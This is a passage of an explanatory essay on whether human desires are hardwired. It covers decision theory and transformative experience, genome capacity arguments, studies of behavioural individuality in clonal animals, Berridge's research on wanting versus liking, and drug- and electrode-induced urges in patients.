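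Her argument relies on decision theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose a woman in a restaurant is choosing between steak and an unusual seafood dish. She is sure to enjoy the steak, which is worth 6 to her. The seafood has a 30 percent chance of being delicious, worth 9, and a 70 percent chance of being chewy, worth 1. Its expected value is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4, so she should order the steak. She can supply these numbers because she has eaten good and bad seafood before.

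Sally, one of Paul's characters, has always thought a child would make her happy. Suppose she values a childless life at 6 and somehow knows she has a 70 percent chance of enjoying parenthood.

| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Value to Sally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | She enjoys being a parent | 0.7 | missing |
| Have a child | She is miserable as a parent | 0.3 | missing |
| Remain childless | Her life goes on much as before | 1 | 6 |

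If enjoying parenthood is worth 9 to Sally and misery is worth 2, having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, and she should have one. If enjoying it is worth only 7, the expected value is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.5, and she should not. So the right choice depends on how much enjoying parenthood would be worth to her, which she doesn't know. The table also assumes probabilities that she is unlikely to know.

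Paul explains why the values are missing with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but she won't know what red looks like until she sees it. Paul adds that Mary can't put a value on leaving the room, because she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people have to go through it to know what it is like, and *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, is usually only epistemically transformative. Having a first child is often both, so Sally as a mother might judge her life by preferences that she doesn't have now.

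Decision theorists have rules for choosing without knowing the probabilities. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul objects that this rule still requires values, and that Sally can't tell from the word "miserable" how intense the misery would be. But the rule needs only a ranking of outcomes. If Sally can assume that being a miserable parent is worse than being childless, then under the rule she should remain childless. The same goes for anyone else in her position, however much they like the idea of children, so the rule doesn't justify the usual way of deciding.

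Sally could instead find out how other parents fare. In many of the studies Paul cites, parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives on average, although in some, fathers were more satisfied. If Sally followed the averages, she might have to remain childless even though she has always wanted a child. Paul finds it bizarre that her own feelings wouldn't count.

Paul goes too far, however, when she says Sally can't determine the missing values with any accuracy. People who have never broken a leg don't know what it is like, but they know they would rather not break one. Sally may similarly know she would hate the sleepless nights and love teaching a child to read. Paul's point about changing preferences is harder to answer, because having a baby might change how much Sally minds losing sleep.

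If Paul is right, people can't know by looking inward what they will want after such an experience. Logic and computing set further limits on how well anything can predict itself. But an outsider might predict better. Paul accepts that if a perfect physical duplicate of Sally had a child first and reported how she valued the experience, Sally could fill in her table. Paul's argument also doesn't count against the new desires being inborn. A parent's love for a newborn may be one of the most strongly inborn human desires, yet it can still surprise the parent. Paul suggests that hormones may cause some of the change in new parents.

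### Working towards a value one doesn't have

On Callard's view, becoming a parent is a gradual change, and the decision to have a child is one moment in it. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that future parents fantasize about having children and spend time with other people's. Paul could reply that looking after a nephew is a poor guide to having a child of one's own. But if the change is gradual, Sally may learn something about the missing values before she has to decide.

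Callard calls the effort to acquire a new value *aspiration*. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives the example of someone who happens to be in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, and becomes interested in it. Chance may explain his first interest, but not the years he spends developing it into a passion. He differs from a woman who joins a gym to be healthy. She already values health and is trying to acquire a habit that serves it, while he is trying to learn to value something he only partly appreciates.

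This raises a problem that Callard adapts from Galen Strawson. If the man's love of fine food follows from values he already had, he hasn't really changed. If it doesn't follow from them, the change just happened to him. Either way, he hasn't made himself into someone new.

Callard answers that Strawson's problem rests on the assumption that a person's earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She thinks that in aspiration the later self sets it. When the novice can't taste the difference between two broths, he falls short of the expert he is trying to become. Callard calls his reasons for practising *proleptic*, or anticipatory. They have one side that appeals to him now, such as the pleasure of a good meal, and another that he will fully understand only later.

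Callard allows that the novice's present desires and thoughts may cause everything he does, as in any ordinary explanation. The later self is only the standard by which those desires and thoughts succeed or fail, so her account doesn't require the future to cause the past.

But later selves can have bad judgment. A man slowly drawn into a cult may also look back and say that this was what he was after all along. Callard therefore needs another reason to think fine food is worth learning to love and the cult isn't. It is also unclear whose standard applies if the novice gives up after a year, because his expert self will never exist. Callard could appeal to people who already appreciate good food, but then the standard would come from them, not from his later self.

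Aspiration complicates the claim about origin, because neither genes nor luck would produce the new value without the person's own work. Callard also thinks that aspirants can't be sure they want a value until they have acquired it. A teacher who already has the value may predict better than they can what they will come to love. Her argument doesn't affect the claim about constitution.

### A mechanism for learning what to want

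A reductionist can try to show that a learning mechanism would do all of this, including aspire. Suppose a student gets a reward of 2 from listening to a string quartet and 5 from watching television. If nothing else mattered, she would watch television. But since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea, computer scientists have given some programs a simple form of curiosity, an extra reward for getting better at predicting what comes next. If the student gets a curiosity reward of 4 from the quartet and none from television, the totals are 6 and 5, so she listens to the quartet.

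As she listens, she begins to hear patterns she couldn't hear before. Her enjoyment of the quartet rises to 7, and the curiosity reward falls to zero because she has little left to learn. She still prefers the quartet, now by 7 to 5. She has acquired this taste through her own repeated choices. The example assumes that her enjoyment grows with practice. The reductionist has to explain that growth, perhaps by an inborn pleasure in recognizing patterns. If her enjoyment didn't grow, she would go back to television once her curiosity ran out, as many music students do.

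A reductionist should expect Sally's missing numbers, because a learner like this would have the same problem. It can only guess the value of situations it has never been in, using its starting assumptions or situations that seem similar. If an experience also changes how rewarding other things are, as having a baby might, the learner's old estimates will mislead it.

Callard could accept this account of what causes the student to keep listening. But she would add that the student is trying to hear the music correctly, and that a reward for better predictions doesn't explain what "correctly" means. A reductionist could reply that the student also has the goal of hearing what her teacher hears. This would explain how she uses a standard, but not why the standard is good.

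Sartre would reject the mechanism, because he denied that anything physical could give an ambition its meaning. Dreyfus, Paul and Callard don't have that reason to reject it. Their arguments concern what people can specify or know about their desires in advance, and people may be just as ignorant of this if their brains learn what to want.

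## How far genes and early life settle what is wanted

Reward theorists trace acquired tastes, such as a love of stamps or string quartets, to a few inborn rewards, but they leave open how many there are and how specific they can be. Genes that make people fear death or care about their families sound more plausible than a gene for collecting stamps, but some researchers think a genome couldn't specify even those motives.

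### More wiring than the genome can list

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four letters, so each can carry 2 bits of information, and the whole genome can hold at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

which is less than a gigabyte. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the genome's capacity with the wiring of the brain. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To say where one connection leads, a list has to pick out one neuron from 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The complete list would take

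10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of it described the brain. (Zador puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, slightly above what these figures give.)

The comparison is different for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes just over 8 bits, so listing all the connections takes only about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome, with roughly 100 million letters, can hold 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

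Zador concluded that human genes can settle much of what people want. The calculation treats every connection as a separate choice, but a short rule can wire a large brain. The rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, for example, works for any number of neurons. Zador thinks that genomes contain rules like this but more useful, and that most animal behaviour comes from them and not from learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and rats have an inborn aversion to fox urine. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

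The arithmetic rules out a genome that lists a person's wants connection by connection, which hardly anyone had proposed, but it doesn't rule out inborn wants that a short rule could produce. Natural selection can also favor learning some things, because surroundings change faster than genes. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

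### Wanting something one has yet to learn about

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised a problem that even a much larger genome would not solve. Suppose that selection favoured a circuit that frightened people whenever they thought about death. This circuit would need a connection to the cells that represent death. But children have to learn what death is, and the cells that come to represent it probably lie in different places in different brains. Genes therefore can't fix the connection in advance. Cells at the back of the eye, however, are in a predictable place in everyone, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces, and connect the detector to reward.

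Turner drew the same conclusion about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner, and someone else's higher status. On this view, no gene directly rewards or punishes these thoughts. Genes set up the learning system and some simple rewards, and people come to care about these things through them.

One possible answer is that concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain because people learn them in a similar order. Turner replied that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. An inborn circuit connected to the place where sighted people represent the idea of a person would miss that idea in someone blind, yet blind people also care about others. This reply works only against circuits that find concepts by location. A commenter on the essay suggested that genes could instead identify a concept by its associations, such as its links to serious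 illness and loss of consciousness. Turner thought this possible but unlikely, and put the chance that genes reach several such concepts by any route at about 4 percent, later at 8 and finally at 3. These numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured anything that would settle the question.

Another commenter objected that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, the outer part of the brain where most human learning happens. As the cortex learns to predict those bodily states, its concepts become tied to them. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old fear circuits because the cortex has learned to predict fear. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but doubted that anyone had shown that the mechanism works for abstract ideas.

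### Crude cues

Turner was building on an argument by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that train the rest of the brain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes accepts that these circuits can't simply locate a learned concept, but argues that they can steer learning towards it with crude cues.

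Byrnes's simplest example is the gosling that follows its mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a basic image detector responds to anything roughly mother-like in view. Each response trains a separate predictor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. After those three hours the training stops for good, and the predictor's output then rewards the gosling for staying close to whatever the predictor learned to recognize. In nature this is nearly always the mother goose, but goslings hatched away from their mothers have attached themselves to boots and boxes. The attachment is well documented, but the mechanism is Byrnes's proposal, and he says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

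If he is right, genes supply a rough detector, a period for learning and a connection to reward, while the gosling's surroundings supply the object. Turner accepts that imprinting can work this way, since it relies on what the animal sees. But Turner couldn't think of any cue that would reliably show that someone is being cheated, and many human wants depend on such judgments.

Byrnes thinks people are born wanting others to like and admire them. One of his reasons is that small children crave admiration before it brings them any obvious benefit. But recognizing admiration can require a good understanding of language and of other people. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves this problem by briefly echoing what others feel. When a man sees someone take a punch in the stomach, his idea of that person's pain overlaps with his idea of his own, so it sets off a weak wince. An inborn circuit can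 detect the wince without any concept of another person. It could also detect similar echoes when a friend is impressed or a rival is happy, and respond with pleasure to the first and envy to the second.

This would give a more definite basis to the taste for approval, which may explain why soldiers want medals and why the boy wanted his first stamps. But the evidence is still thin. Byrnes relies largely on introspection and on his failure to think of another way to build most social instincts, and he still called the theory a sketch in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

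Buss's theory of mate choice needs a mechanism of this kind too. No gene can detect good financial prospects, because people have to learn about money. In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers*, Byrnes proposes that women tend to be attracted to a man if thinking about him makes their bodily arousal jump. This would happen with men who could greatly affect a woman's life because they are rich, famous or physically imposing. Byrnes wrote the essay quickly and took some popular stereotypes on trust, so it shows how genes could favour such a preference without showing that they do.

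### Same genes, different behaviour

If genes settled what animals do, animals with the same genes should behave alike in the same surroundings. Julia Freund and colleagues tested this in 2013 (annotated in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*). They kept 40 almost genetically identical inbred female mice together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, nesting boxes and tubes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The team scored how evenly each mouse spread its time, from zero if it never left one antenna to the maximum if it spent equal time at all 20. The mice grew less and less alike, and the variance in their scores was 22 times as large at the end as at the beginning.

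That figure exaggerates the change because the scores were running totals over four periods. If every mouse had repeated its first score three more times, each total would have been four times as large, and the variance, which depends on squared differences, would have grown 16-fold without any mouse changing. But the mice did change, since a mouse's roaming in the first period didn't reliably predict how fast its total grew later. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) avoids the problem by averaging each period separately, and reports growing differences among 38 mice over 12 weeks. Some kept exploring, while others settled into fewer places.

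*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 genetically identical mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard housing, and found that variability increased in only some traits. Roaming is also indirect evidence about wanting, because a mouse that explores widely may enjoy novelty or may be avoiding an aggressive mouse.

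To rule out bullying as the cause of individual differences, researchers need animals that grow up alone. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. They separated 31 fish from their siblings at birth, another 31 after a week in a group of four, and 32 after four weeks. When the fish were seven weeks old, the team measured how far each one swam alone in a round tank in five minutes, on four different days. Consistent differences between individuals made up about 30 percent of the variation even among the fish isolated from birth, and growing up in company had no detectable effect on the size of these differences. The rest of the variation came mostly from each fish swimming further on some days than on others.

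Conditions were not perfectly identical. Neighbouring fish shared water and could smell one another, and the temperature could vary by up to a degree. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that such tiny differences may compound. For example, a fish that happens to find food by swimming may then swim more and so find more food. Random events in brain development are another possible explanation.

Later work suggests that some of what looks like chance comes from the mother. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 cloned mollies for 12 hours a day over their first four weeks.

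| Behaviour | Variation due to which mother a fish had | Variation due to other lasting differences between fish |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 66% | 6% |
| Time spent near a shelter | 2% | 27% |

The mothers were also clones, and their behaviour didn't predict that of their young. Gallagher and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is something in the mother's body, such as her hormones or the nutrients she passes on. Time near the shelter seems the better measure of a want, since a fish that stays there presumably wants safety more than one that leaves, but the mother had little effect on it. Fish living in water that carried the smell of a predator swam more slowly and stayed near the shelter more, but they differed from one another as much as the other fish did.

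Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth. An earlier study of the species, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), describes the fish as "born unique". But in the newer experiment, consistent differences were small on the first day and grew over the month.

### Chance before experience

Fruit flies show what such a beginning can look like in the brain. In 2020, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues studied a group of neurons in the fly's visual system whose wiring differs between the left and right sides. The size of this difference varies from fly to fly and isn't inherited. The team let flies walk between two stripes that they could see but not reach, a test called Buridan's paradigm. The more lopsided a fly's wiring, the more directly it headed for a stripe. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the link between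 wiring and behaviour disappeared. When they made the wiring more lopsided, the flies headed for the stripes more directly, which showed that the wiring was a cause of the behaviour.

Walking towards a stripe is very different from wanting revenge, but the experiment separates two things that the word "hardwired" conflates. The fly's tendency is hardwired in the sense that early development fixed it before the fly had seen anything. Yet the fly's genes did not settle it, and a clone of the fly might behave differently. The tendency came from neither genes nor experience, though people who argue about nature and nurture tend to assume that whatever doesn't come from genes must come from experience.

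The same may be true of people. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* points out that human brains use the same cellular mechanisms, and suggests that chance might explain some of the differences between identical twins who grew up together. Twin studies can't show how much, because they don't separate such chance from experiences the twins don't share or from measurement error.

### Desires set by accident

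Deer mice dig like their biological parents whoever raises them, but sexual attraction in sheep and goats depends much more on upbringing. In a 1998 study, Keith Kendrick and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn kids to sheep mothers. The young animals grew up in mixed groups, so they also met their own species. As adults, the males strongly preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species, and they kept this preference even after three years with only their own species. The effect was weaker in females and wore off within a year or two.

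The experiment was small, and it can't show which features of the foster mother mattered, because she differs from a biological mother in smell, voice, looks and milk all at once. But it does show that genes didn't fix even which species these males desired. Genes may instead have fixed a tendency to be attracted to whatever resembles the animal that fed them, which in a normal flock nearly always leads males to desire their own species.

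Chance experiences in adulthood can also have lasting effects. Falih Köksal and colleagues (2004) repeatedly showed male Japanese quail an object made of terry cloth just before letting them mate with a female. About half of the males began trying to mate with the object. The researchers then kept showing the males the object but stopped bringing the female. Males that had only approached the object gradually lost interest, while those that had tried to mate with it continued to do so.

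The first group behaved like the learner whose juice stops coming, while the second behaved more like the stamp collector who carries on without praise. Mating with the cloth may have been rewarding in itself, so the cloth kept its value without the female. This could be part of the process missing from Schroeder's theory, but it doesn't explain why only half the males began mating with the cloth when all had the same training.

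Researchers can't raise children this way, so they have to look for differences in upbringing that arose by chance. Magnus Enquist and colleagues (2011) surveyed 2,082 members of internet groups for people attracted to pregnant or breastfeeding women. They asked about siblings, because a child with younger siblings is likely to have seen its mother pregnant. Every pair of siblings has one older and one younger member, so across all the children in any set of families, the numbers of older and younger siblings must be equal. The people in the survey had more younger siblings than this balance would predict. An unusually large number had been between about one and a half and five years old when their mother was pregnant or breastfeeding.

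The result fits the idea that people have a sensitive period similar to that of lambs, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. The respondents were volunteers, and the same pattern would appear if eldest children were keener to join such groups or fill in questionnaires. Millions of eldest children also see their mother pregnant at that age and never develop the attraction, so at most the experience makes it more likely.

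### Contingency in people and other animals

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that desire is hardwired in origin. Genes can build in a desire directly when a simple, predictable signal, such as a sweet taste, marks its object. For most other things, they seem to fix only a rough cue or a time of life when the animal learns most readily, and learning determines what it comes to want. Even a strong and permanent desire can therefore have an accidental object. The ram that prefers goats was as unable to choose his preference as a ram that prefers sheep, and his preference is just as determined.

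Contingency is not enough to make a desire distinctively human, because chance also shapes what animals pursue. Some opponents of hardwiring take contingency as a sign that human desire differs in kind from animal need. Freud's distinction between drive and instinct encourages this view, since it gives animals fixed objects and leaves people to find theirs. But a gosling that follows a boot found its object by accident. Chance affects how animals behave as well. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (2023) lists differences among genetically near-identical flies, fish, mice and aphids, none of which has a language or a family history that could explain those differences.

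A Lacanian could reply that accidents can shape people's desires through language, which they cannot do in quail. Only a speaker of German could have connected rats with instalments as Freud's patient did. This may well be a real difference between people and other animals, but the fact that a desire might have turned out otherwise is no evidence for it.

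## Whether a mechanism can produce excessive wanting

Excess might still set human desire apart, even if contingency doesn't. People chase things that no longer give them pleasure, or that they know will ruin them. Researchers have created wants like these in rats by stimulating their brains, and doctors have created them in patients by accident. These cases count against the argument, made by some opponents of hardwiring, that such desires can't be states of the brain because a mechanism that evolved to meet needs would stop once it had met them.

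### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, came to think that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. Many neuroscientists had thought that dopamine produced enjoyment. To measure pleasure without relying on how hard an animal will work for something, Berridge studied rats' reactions to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste something nasty.

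Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats would have starved beside a full bowl, but they still made pleased faces when sugar water ran into their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine makes a reward, or a cue for one, attractive and hard to ignore, but doesn't produce pleasure. They call this pull "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered wish. A smoker who has decided to quit can still feel drawn to a packet on the table.

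Berridge and Terry Robinson had already applied this idea to addiction in 1993. Addicts often crave a drug more as they enjoy it less, which is puzzling if they crave the pleasure. Berridge and Robinson proposed that repeated doses make the dopamine system respond more and more strongly to the drug and its cues, while the pleasure does not grow to match.

The pull of a cue also depends on the state of the body. The smell of bread draws a hungry person more than a full one. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates. Berridge and Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) tested how much a change in bodily state could alter a cue's pull.

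### A lever that announced a disgusting taste

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. Whenever a metal lever slid out of the wall, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was paired with sugar water, and a third lever was paired with nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

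After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third one. Once their salt balance had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

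The simple learner with the light and the juice couldn't have done this, because it would have had to taste the salt again and like it before the lever became attractive. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted *salt*, not just something bad, and their brains must have reassessed how much salt was worth.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a way to calculate such changes. If we leave out later rewards, the pull of a cue is

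pull = *r* + log κ,

where *r* is the value the animal has learned and κ represents the present state of its brain. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, and since log 1 = 0, the pull is −2 and the rat retreats. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3, and the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1. The rat now approaches. Multiplying *r* by κ would not work, because it would make the lever even more repellent.

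The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. Nobody measured κ independently, and κ must apply to salt alone, since the sugar lever became no more attractive. Some evidence of what happens in the brain comes from *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), which reports that the taste of salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine cells below its resting level. In rats short of salt, the same taste raised their activity more than sugar had. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) shows that a computer program can also imitate salt appetite if its reward depends on how far the body is from balance.

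However, the salt experiment isn't a case of excess. The rats' bodies were signalling a need for salt, and the rats liked it when they tasted it, making pleased faces 40 times as often as on any earlier day. The experiment shows that wanting can come before any experience of pleasure, but not that it can occur without any pleasure at all.

### Attraction to a rod that gives shocks

A better test would make an animal want something that hurts it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make cells in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to light. They put each rat in a box with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. Whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser shone on those cells through an optical fibre. Control rats had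 the same surgery and laser, but their cells did not respond to the light.

The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding at it, as rats do with threatening objects. In 20-minute sessions, the stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Two-thirds of them chewed or nibbled the rod, even though it shocked their mouths. When the researchers put a block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each. Stimulated rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod.

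The rats seem to have felt the shocks. They flinched as the control rats did, and when the researchers switched off the laser, the rats stopped chewing the rod after the first shock and began kicking bedding at it. The same stimulation increased their fear of a tone that signaled an inescapable shock. Warlow and colleagues acknowledge that the stimulation may have dulled the pain in a few rats, but dulled pain alone would not explain why the rats climbed over a block to reach the rod.

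Another possibility is that the rats wanted the laser and put up with the shocks. Only 7 of 29 rats worked much for the laser when it came alone. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) reports a less clear result from a repeat of the experiment, in which about 60 percent of the rats worked for the laser alone. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, against fewer than 2 for the controls. Those that never worked for the laser alone still took about 14, compared with about 17 for those that did, though with only 11 rats in the first group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But a dummy rod that delivered the laser without the shock attracted stimulated rats no more than controls. The shock therefore seems to have added to the attraction, perhaps because the stimulation amplified a response that the shock had already set off.

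Warlow and colleagues distinguish between wanting an object that causes pain and wanting the pain itself. Their rats sniffed around a rod that hurt them, sometimes held back a paw, and eventually came too close, but they did not throw themselves on it. A gambler can similarly be drawn to the casino without wanting to lose money. Freud took people's return to painful situations as a sign of something more basic than the search for pleasure. The rats also returned to something painful, but they did so because of a brain circuit that normally helps animals pursue food.

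Whether the rats *desired* the rod depends partly on the theory of desire. An action theorist can say that they did, because they overcame obstacles to reach it. A pleasure theorist could call the pull a compulsion rather than a desire, since touching the rod gave them no apparent pleasure. But by the same reasoning, an addict who no longer enjoys a drug doesn't want it, which is hard to believe. Defenders of a subtler pleasure theory, such as Carruthers's, could say that the thought of the rod pleased the rats even though touching it hurt, but nobody has measured whether it did.

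The experiment is also artificial, since laser stimulation of the amygdala doesn't occur in nature. It shows that a brain *can* produce a want like this, but not that ordinary self-destructive wants arise the same way.

### Drugs and electrodes in people

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine. Many patients take a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts on the same receptors as dopamine, and some of them develop new urges. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about gambling, sex, shopping and binge eating. They found a compulsive problem with at least one of these in 17.1 percent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of those not taking one. MDedge, a medical news site, gives rates for pathological gambling (3.5 percent of patients taking an agonist, 1.6 percent of those not taking one) and compulsive sexual behaviour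 (4.4 percent and 1.7 percent).

Patients off the agonists weren't drug-free. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease* reports that 98.1 percent of the whole group took either an agonist or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Patients also weren't randomly assigned to take agonists. Doctors prescribe them more often to younger patients, who may be more likely to gamble anyway.

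Later research strengthens the case that the drugs cause these problems. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort*, found similar rates in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent among patients on an agonist and 6.9 percent among those not taking one. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, and about 45 percent had such a problem at some point in five years. According to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*, problems became more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually went away after patients stopped the drug. That wouldn't normally happen if patients gambled only because they were younger and already liked gambling.

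These figures show that a drug can make people want things to excess. The surveys did not measure pleasure, so they cannot establish that patients wanted these things without enjoying them. Some patients may have enjoyed gambling more than ever.

An electrode can also give someone a new taste. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a patient in Amsterdam who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. His anxiety and compulsions eased greatly. He had never cared much for music, though for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About six months after the operation, he happened to hear Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He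 bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years listened to almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

A single case can show that an effect is possible. This one is stronger evidence than a before-and-after account because the current was interrupted and Mr. B.'s taste came and went with it. But the interruptions were accidental, not part of a blinded test. The case also can't show how often stimulation changes people's tastes, since doctors are unlikely to report patients whose tastes stay the same.

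Mantione and colleagues considered whether Mr. B.'s interest in Cash was a new obsession, but rejected this because he enjoyed the music and felt no anxiety when he couldn't listen. So this was not a case of wanting without liking. They thought his new confidence might have contributed. He had begun calling himself "Mr. B. II", and he felt like the hero of a film when he listened to Cash. The current may therefore have changed his taste partly by changing how he saw himself.

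### Bigger than any real egg

Excessive wanting can arise without electrodes or drugs. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) how an oystercatcher, a shorebird, will try to sit on a giant model egg instead of its own. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen found that they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call these exaggerated objects *supernormal stimuli*.

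A simple rule could produce the oystercatcher's mistake. Suppose the strength of its urge to sit on an egg-shaped object equals the object's length in centimetres. Its own eggs are nearly 6 centimetres long, so the rule makes it choose them over smaller pebbles. A plaster egg 15 centimetres long produces an urge of 15, more than twice as strong as the urge a real egg produces. Natural selection would not have favoured an upper limit, because oystercatchers didn't come across eggs that big.

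A mechanism for meeting needs doesn't have to stop where the need stops, because it responds to a sign of what the animal needs rather than to the need itself, and the sign can grow stronger while the need stays the same. People's taste for sweetness probably works similarly. It helped their ancestors find ripe fruit, and confectioners can now make things much sweeter than fruit.

But exaggeration explains only some excessive wanting. The stamp missing from a collector's album isn't an exaggerated version of anything his ancestors needed. A man who ruins himself over a feud with his neighbour may be responding to an exaggerated threat to his rank, but the neighbour's insult matters to him because of what it means.

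### Causes and meanings

In 2007 the psychoanalysts Rachel Blass and Zvi Carmeli attacked *neuropsychoanalysis*, a movement that tries to connect psychoanalysis with brain research. They argued that the same thought can mean different things depending on what preceded it and the situation in which it occurs, so nobody could find its meaning by observing the brain at the time (quoted in Dall'Aglio, 2024, *Lacanian Reflections on the Neuropsychoanalysis Debate*). They compared this to explaining Van Gogh's paintings by the chemistry of the paint. The paintings couldn't exist without paint, but nobody could learn from its chemistry what an artist sees in them.

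Suppose two Parkinson's patients on the same dose of the same drug can't stop playing slot machines. One is trying to win back the house his father lost. The other has let her children make her decisions since the diagnosis, and gambling is the one thing she does without asking them. The drug may explain why neither can stop, but not what gambling means to either of them.

Lacanians object to neuropsychoanalysis on different grounds, because they don't think the main task of analysis is to find meanings. They look for words that keep returning in a patient's speech, like the *Ratten* of Freud's patient, and for *jouissance*, Lacan's term for a satisfaction beyond pleasure that may be painful. In 2019 Yves Vanderveken directed a congress in Brussels called "The Unconscious and the Brain: Nothing in Common". He argued that "the brain does not know the drive", a line Dall'Aglio quotes in *No-thing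 in common between the unconscious and the brain*. Vanderveken accepted that doctors can change people's behaviour by acting on the brain, but held that subjectivity is a different matter.

Dall'Aglio, himself a Lacanian, objects that Vanderveken admits the effect on behaviour but dismisses what it implies for the mind. Mr. B.'s case supports this objection, because the current changed what moved him, and perhaps who he felt he was, as well as how often he played certain records.

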